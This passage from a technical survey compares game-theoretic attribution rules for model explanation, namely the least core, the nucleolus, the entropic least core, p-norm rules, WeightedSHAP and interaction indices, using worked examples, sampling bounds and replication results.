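The most common way to select a division is to take the one with the smallest sum of squares, which Yan and Procaccia call the egalitarian least core. Li and colleagues prove that it satisfies efficiency and symmetry, and that a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition receives that amount. Of the properties they consider, it lacks only linearity.

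The nucleolus is a stricter selector, which one can compute with a series of linear programs:

1. Find ε*, and fix the excess of every coalition that has an excess of ε* in all the least-core divisions.
2. Minimise the largest excess among the remaining coalitions, and fix the coalitions that reach it in all the best divisions.
3. Repeat until only one division is left.

In the lender's game, the first step fixes income's share at 4. The next largest excesses are those of income with the deposit (4 minus the deposit's share) and income with the guarantor (the deposit's share minus 3). They are equal when the deposit's share is 3.5.

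| Rule | Income | Deposit | Guarantor | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Least core, smallest sum of squares | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Nucleolus | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The sum-of-squares rule gives the deposit and the guarantor equal credit, although the deposit adds at least as much as the guarantor to every coalition. The rule can remove even large differences in Shapley shares. In the supermodular game with Shapley shares of 5, 3 and 1, it gives each feature 3, because that division is in the core and no other has a smaller sum of squares. So Yan and Procaccia are wrong to say that the Shapley value coincides with the egalitarian core in convex games.

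The result also depends on whether the program's constraints include the full set. Yan and Procaccia include it, which stops ε from falling below zero, so their selector chooses from the whole core when there is one. Kera and colleagues leave it out, so in the same game ε* is −1.5 and the sum-of-squares rule gives 3.75, 3.75 and 1.5. The nucleolus gives 4.75, 2.75 and 1.5, which keeps the order of the Shapley values.

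In the six-player game with two distractors, the sum-of-squares rule gives each of the four useful features 17.5, although their own contributions range from 6 to 14. The nucleolus preserves these differences exactly, so it is the better selector if the analyst can compute it.

### Solving the program from a sample

With 30 features the program has over a billion constraints, so Yan and Procaccia sample coalitions at random and solve the program with only the constraints for those coalitions. They prove that with a sample of order (n + log(1/Δ))/δ², there is a probability of at least 1 − Δ that at most a fraction δ of all coalitions are short by more than ε*. This works partly because leaving out constraints cannot raise the minimum, so the ε from the sample is never above ε*.

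If the guarantee also allows a small extra shortfall, the required sample grows only with the logarithm of n. But this bound depends on the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest coalition values. The ratio is modest when the values are classification accuracies, which rarely fall far below chance. In an explanation of a single prediction, some coalitions may have a value of zero, which makes the bound infinite.

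The nucleolus is much harder to approximate this way. Yan and Procaccia prove that, for games with n ≥ 9 players, any algorithm that reliably gets most excesses nearly right for every game and every sampling distribution needs a sample that grows at least as fast as 2^(n/3). This is a worst-case result, so special types of game may need fewer samples.

Their feature experiments used three small datasets, on congressional votes, breast cancer and wine chemistry. The value of a set of features was the test accuracy of a logistic regression trained on that set, and the datasets were small enough to compute every value. Even a small sample of coalitions gave a division that satisfied nearly all the least-core constraints. For the nucleolus, most coalitions' excesses were off by more than 0.01 even when the sample included a sizeable fraction of all coalitions.

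In the experiments, the sampling works as the theorem guarantees. They don't test whether the least core ranks features better than the Shapley value, and the share of satisfied constraints is a lenient measure. In the retail forecaster that Delbianco and Tohmé studied, the Shapley value satisfies 97% of the least-core constraints, although its largest shortfall is well above the minimum.

Harris and colleagues give an example of how much the remaining constraints can matter. Suppose there are 20 players, and players 1 to 10 together achieve the full value of 1. If a coalition needs all ten of them to achieve that value, then ε* = 0. If players 11 to 20 together can also achieve it, then ε* = 1/2. The two games differ on only 1,023 of about a million coalitions, so a sample of a few hundred coalitions would probably miss the difference.

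Their own method searches for the constraints that matter. It solves the program for a few coalitions, looks for a coalition that the solution gives too little credit, adds its constraint and solves again. They used it to divide credit among 32 documents that a language model read before answering a question, where a set of documents is worth 1 if it leads to a correct answer. Searching at random for sets with too little credit found divisions with similar or smaller shortfalls than Yan and Procaccia's sampling, using 3 to 17 times fewer model calls. Letting a language model suggest the sets took even fewer calls but usually left larger shortfalls.

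If every coalition is worth 0 or 1, adding players never lowers that value, and shares can't be negative, then the least-core program needs constraints only for the minimal coalitions worth 1. This applies to the corrected SHAP scores, which assign a value of 1 to a set of features if it guarantees the prediction. Anyone who has listed the minimal sufficient sets can then find the least core exactly without going through all the coalitions.

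### Repeating the data experiments

Yan and Procaccia's practical evidence for the least core comes mainly from data valuation, where the players are training examples instead of features. They removed the highest- or lowest-valued examples, retrained the model and measured its accuracy. With a limited number of retrainings, the least core did clearly better than two Shapley estimators on synthetic data and slightly better on photos of dogs and fish.

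Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, repeated these experiments. They reproduced the feature results on sampled constraints almost exactly, but the data valuation results held up less well:

- The least core was better at finding the most valuable examples. On the photos its lead over the better Shapley estimator was only about half a percentage point, and with the smallest budget the Shapley estimator was ahead.
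- Neither method was clearly better at finding the least valuable examples.
- After adding noise to a fifth of the examples, both methods found fewer than half of the noisy ones, even at the highest noise level.
- In a test with deliberately wrong labels, the Shapley estimator's detection rate was about 50% higher than the least core's.

On the synthetic data, removing one example at a time and recording the change in accuracy did about as well as either method. This suggests the test was too easy to reveal much about the least core.

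Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado conclude that the sampled least core is hard to apply because it is very sensitive to the choice of score, such as accuracy or average precision. They would use a Shapley method to find outliers, and perhaps the least core to select interesting examples. They also found that the original code forced every share to be non-negative, a restriction they left out. Under that restriction, even harmful examples cannot receive negative credit.

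Later results are similarly mixed. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* avoids linear programming by repeatedly adjusting the shares of coalitions that receive too little. The shares are again non-negative. The least core was better than the Shapley value at finding important examples in house-price and diabetes data, but worse on human ratings of chatbots. When the players were features, the two rules gave correlated scores but ranked the features differently, particularly when no small group of features dominated.

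### The entropic least core

The largest excess is awkward to minimise because it depends on whichever coalition happens to be worst off. Kera and colleagues replace it with a smooth function of all the excesses:

ε_η(x) = η × ln[the sum, over every S except the empty and full sets, of exp((v(S) − x(S))/η)].

The entropic least core is the division of v(N) that minimises this function. The temperature η > 0 controls how strongly the largest excesses dominate the sum. ε_η is at least the largest excess and exceeds it by at most η × ln(2ⁿ − 2), which is 0.022 for 16 features and a temperature of 0.002.

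Every temperature gives exactly one division, so the rule doesn't need a selector. As the temperature η approaches zero, the division approaches the nucleolus. At low temperatures, larger excesses count exponentially more than smaller ones, so the minimiser first lowers the largest excess as far as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In the lender's game, a temperature of 1 gives 4.08, 3.56 and 2.36. At 0.1, the division matches the nucleolus of 4, 3.5 and 2.5 to two decimals.

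The calculation uses gradient descent. At each step, every coalition gets a weight proportional to exp(excess/η), and credit moves towards features in heavily weighted coalitions and away from the others. Kera and colleagues start with the temperature η at 1 and lower it in stages to 0.002.

On the congressional voting data, with 16 features, computing the entropic least core took about 5 seconds. Solving the series of linear programs for the nucleolus took about 36 minutes on average when it finished, and half the runs hit a one-hour limit. Neither time includes computing the 65,535 coalition values, each of which requires training a new classifier. The entropic least core makes the nucleolus quick to compute once those values exist, but it doesn't reduce the number of values needed.

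### Why sampling hides harmful features

Computing every value matters most when the aim is to find harmful features. In Kera and colleagues' 60 simulated games with distractors, a 10% sample of the coalitions made every rule worse at picking out the harmful players, but hardly affected how well the least-core rules found the useful ones (1 is a perfect score):

| Rule | Useful, all coalitions | Useful, 10% sample | Harmful, all coalitions | Harmful, 10% sample |
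|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Least core, smallest sum of squares | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Entropic least core | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Useful players add something to every coalition, so almost any sample of coalitions is enough to detect them. But a random sample may rarely include the valuable coalitions in which harmful players do damage.

The entropic least core was better at ranking the harmful players by how much harm they did. With the 10% sample, it put 84% of pairs in the right order, compared with 51% for the sum-of-squares rule.

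Sampling failed badly in a separate test with 12 useful players, two harmful players and a large bonus for the one coalition that contained all the useful players and neither harmful one. With every coalition available, the sum-of-squares rule identified the harmful players perfectly. With a 10% sample, its average score was 0.11, about the lowest possible, because it usually gave the harmful players more credit than all the others. This ranking fits the sampled values, since each harmful player adds 1.2 to an ordinary coalition and each useful player adds about 1.

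The researchers built these games so that harm would be rare, and features in real models may do harm in far more coalitions. Still, the least core is supposed to improve on the Shapley value mainly by exposing rare harm, and the usual way of making it practical to compute removes much of that advantage.

### A one-order division for supermodular games

If a game is supermodular, the analyst doesn't need to solve the least-core program, because the marginal contributions from any single order already form a core division and can be computed from only n coalition values. Harris and colleagues extend this to the case where the analyst has only an estimate w of the true values v, with w(N) = v(N).

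- If v is supermodular, the one-order division computed from w leaves no coalition short by more than twice the sum of the errors |v − w| along that order. With ten features and errors of at most 0.01, that is 0.18 at most.
- If w is supermodular, the division leaves no coalition short by more than the largest error |v(S) − w(S)| over all coalitions.

The first result is useful when there is good reason to believe the features are complements, because only errors on n − 1 coalitions matter. The second applies to the surrogate with no negative interactions that Delbianco and Tohmé fitted to the retail forecaster. Its certified division gave one coalition about 0.715 less than that coalition's value under the real forecaster, so the surrogate must have been wrong by at least that much for some coalition.

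A one-order division is cheap and stable but largely arbitrary, and averaging over orders to remove the arbitrariness leads back to the Shapley value.

### Rules that drop the total

Li and colleagues look for the simple sum that best reproduces the whole game. They choose a constant b and shares x to minimise

the sum, over every coalition S, of |b + x(S) − v(S)|^p,

and use x as the attribution. A higher p puts more weight on the largest errors, and p = ∞ minimises only the largest one. The rule is linear only for p = 2, where it gives the Banzhaf value.

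For the lender's game, p = ∞ gives attributions of 4.67, 4.33 and 2.33 with b = 0. These add up to 11.33 instead of 10, but no group is more than 1.33 short, compared with 2 under the least core. A rule that doesn't fix the total can reduce the largest shortfall by overstating other groups, including the full set.

Li and colleagues compared feature rankings on 12 datasets with small boosted-tree models, scoring each ranking by the sum of the model's outputs as features are added in ranked order. One of the new rules scored best on eight datasets, and the egalitarian least core on two. Choosing the best rule after seeing the results favors the group with more candidates, but the p = 5 rule alone beat the Banzhaf value on 11 datasets and the best of ten Shapley-type averages, including the Shapley value itself, on eight. Many of the margins were small. This is reasonable evidence for using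 p = 5 to rank features that raise the output, but the comparison didn't test whether its scores divide the credit sensibly.

Kwon and Zou's WeightedSHAP instead replaces the Shapley average's equal weights with weights learned from data, one for each context size. These weights can reverse a ranking. In the lender's game, income adds 6 when it comes first, 5.5 on average when it comes second and 2 when it comes last. The deposit adds 3, 4.5 and 3 in the same positions. Income ranks higher under equal weights, but the deposit ranks higher if only the last position counts.

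Kwon and Zou simulated linear models with 100 equally correlated features and measured how quickly the top-ranked features recovered the prediction. Ranking features by the effect of removing each one from the full input did best, followed by the Shapley value and then by the effect of each feature alone. They still prefer a weighted mean of a feature's effects across context sizes, because relying on a single size can make the estimates unstable. Their method, WeightedSHAP, learns these weights, and on several real datasets its top-ranked features recovered predictions better than SHAP's. It is therefore a good choice for summarising a prediction with a few features, but the learned weights don't guarantee any group of features a minimum total attribution.

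### Other ways to divide the total

Il Idrissi and colleagues describe two large families of rules whose attributions always add up to the output. A rule in the Weber set averages marginal contributions over orders of arrival, and may make some orders more likely than others. A rule in the Harsanyi set splits each dividend among its members using any non-negative weights that add up to 1. The Shapley value belongs to both families because it makes all orders equally likely and splits each dividend equally.

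Every Weber rule gives a core division in a supermodular game, because each order does. Every Harsanyi rule does so when no dividend is negative. Neither family is guaranteed to do so in other games, although the right weights can produce a good division for a particular game. For the lender, the nucleolus results from giving weight 1/2 to the order income, guarantor, deposit; 3/8 to deposit, guarantor, income; and 1/8 to guarantor, deposit, income. These weights would not help with an applicant whose features interact differently.

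The families are more useful for building in knowledge or purpose. One existing rule changes the probabilities of the feature orders to reflect which features cause others. Another, proportional marginal effects, divides the variance of a model's output so that features the model doesn't use get no share, even if they correlate with features it does use.

Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate this with f = x₁ + x₂, where all the features have variance 1, x₂ is independent of the others, and an unused feature x₃ has correlation ρ with x₁. For ρ = 0.8, the shares are:

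| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Proportional marginal effects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

x₃ alone explains 0.32 of the variance, but the second rule gives it no credit, leaving it 0.32 short. The Shapley value leaves no group more than 0.16 short, and no division has a smaller largest shortfall. If the question is which inputs the model uses, however, the second rule gives the better answer despite being less stable, so a small largest shortfall is not enough reason to choose a rule.

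### Reporting interactions instead of dividing them

An analyst can report the dividends instead of dividing joint effects among the features. In the lender's game, the dividends are 6, 3 and 1 for the single features, −1 for income and deposit, 0 for income and guarantor, 4 for deposit and guarantor, and −3 for all three. They add up to 10, and a reader can recover the value of any group from them. However, a game with 20 features would have over a million dividends.

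The Shapley interaction index gives one number per pair of features, so 20 features need 190 numbers. It averages the interaction I_ij(T) over all contexts, with equal total weight for each context size. For the lender, the index is −2.5 for income and deposit, −1.5 for income and guarantor, and +2.5 for deposit and guarantor. The negative values show that income overlaps with each of the other two features, and the positive value shows that deposit and guarantor reinforce each other, which a list of three shares cannot show.

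Averaging can still hide instability. In the three-feature majority model, each pair's interactions of +1 and −1 average to zero, as they would in a model with no interactions. An index near zero therefore doesn't prove that features act independently, nor does a positive index prove that a game is supermodular. The index is more useful as a supplement that explains why an attribution is unstable than as a test for instability.

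### The rules compared

The table measures computation by the number of coalition values a rule needs, since obtaining those values usually takes longer than the calculation that follows.

| Rule | Adds up to the output? | Linear? | Guarantee for groups | Cost | Best-supported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Yes | Yes | In the core if the game is supermodular | A sample of orders | Dividing a total by average contribution |
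| Least core, smallest sum of squares | Yes | No | Smallest possible largest shortfall | All coalitions; a sample weakens the guarantee | Measuring instability; finding valuable training examples |
| Nucleolus | Yes | No | As above, then the next largest shortfall, and so on | All coalitions, plus many linear programs | A single least-core division for a small game |
| Entropic least core | Yes | No | Within η × ln(2ⁿ − 2) of the smallest possible shortfall | All coalitions; tested with up to 24 players | Approximating the nucleolus; ranking harmful features |
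| One-order division | Yes | Yes, for a fixed order | In the core if the game is supermodular | n coalitions | A quick stable division when features are known complements |
| Weber and Harsanyi rules | Yes | Yes, for fixed weights | In the core if the game is supermodular (Weber) or has no negative dividends (Harsanyi) | A sample of orders, or all dividends | Building in a causal order |
| p-norm rules | No | Only for p = 2 | None | All coalitions or a sample | Ranking features that raise the output |
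| WeightedSHAP | No | Only for fixed weights | None | A sample of coalitions, plus learning the weights | Recovering a prediction from few features |
| API | No | No | Only for single features, which get at least their solo effect | A sample of orders, with many interactions per order | Finding features that have a large effect alone |
| Interaction indices | Dividends do; averaged indices generally don't | Yes | None, but the full set of dividends allows an exact check | All coalitions, or a sample for pairs | Distinguishing overlap from reinforcement |
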